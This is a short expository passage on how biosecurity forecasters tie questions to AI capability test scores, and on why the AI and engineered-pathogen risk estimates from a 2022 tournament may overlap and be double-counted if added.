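Biosecurity forecasters now use AI capability tests as conditions in their questions because anyone can check a model's score on a laboratory test. This has made the two risks harder to separate. Some forecasters on the 2026 panel thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. If someone used AI to help design a pathogen, a forecaster could reasonably count the resulting deaths under either risk. The 2022 tournament's figures for AI and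 engineered pathogens may already overlap, so adding them could count the same catastrophe twice.
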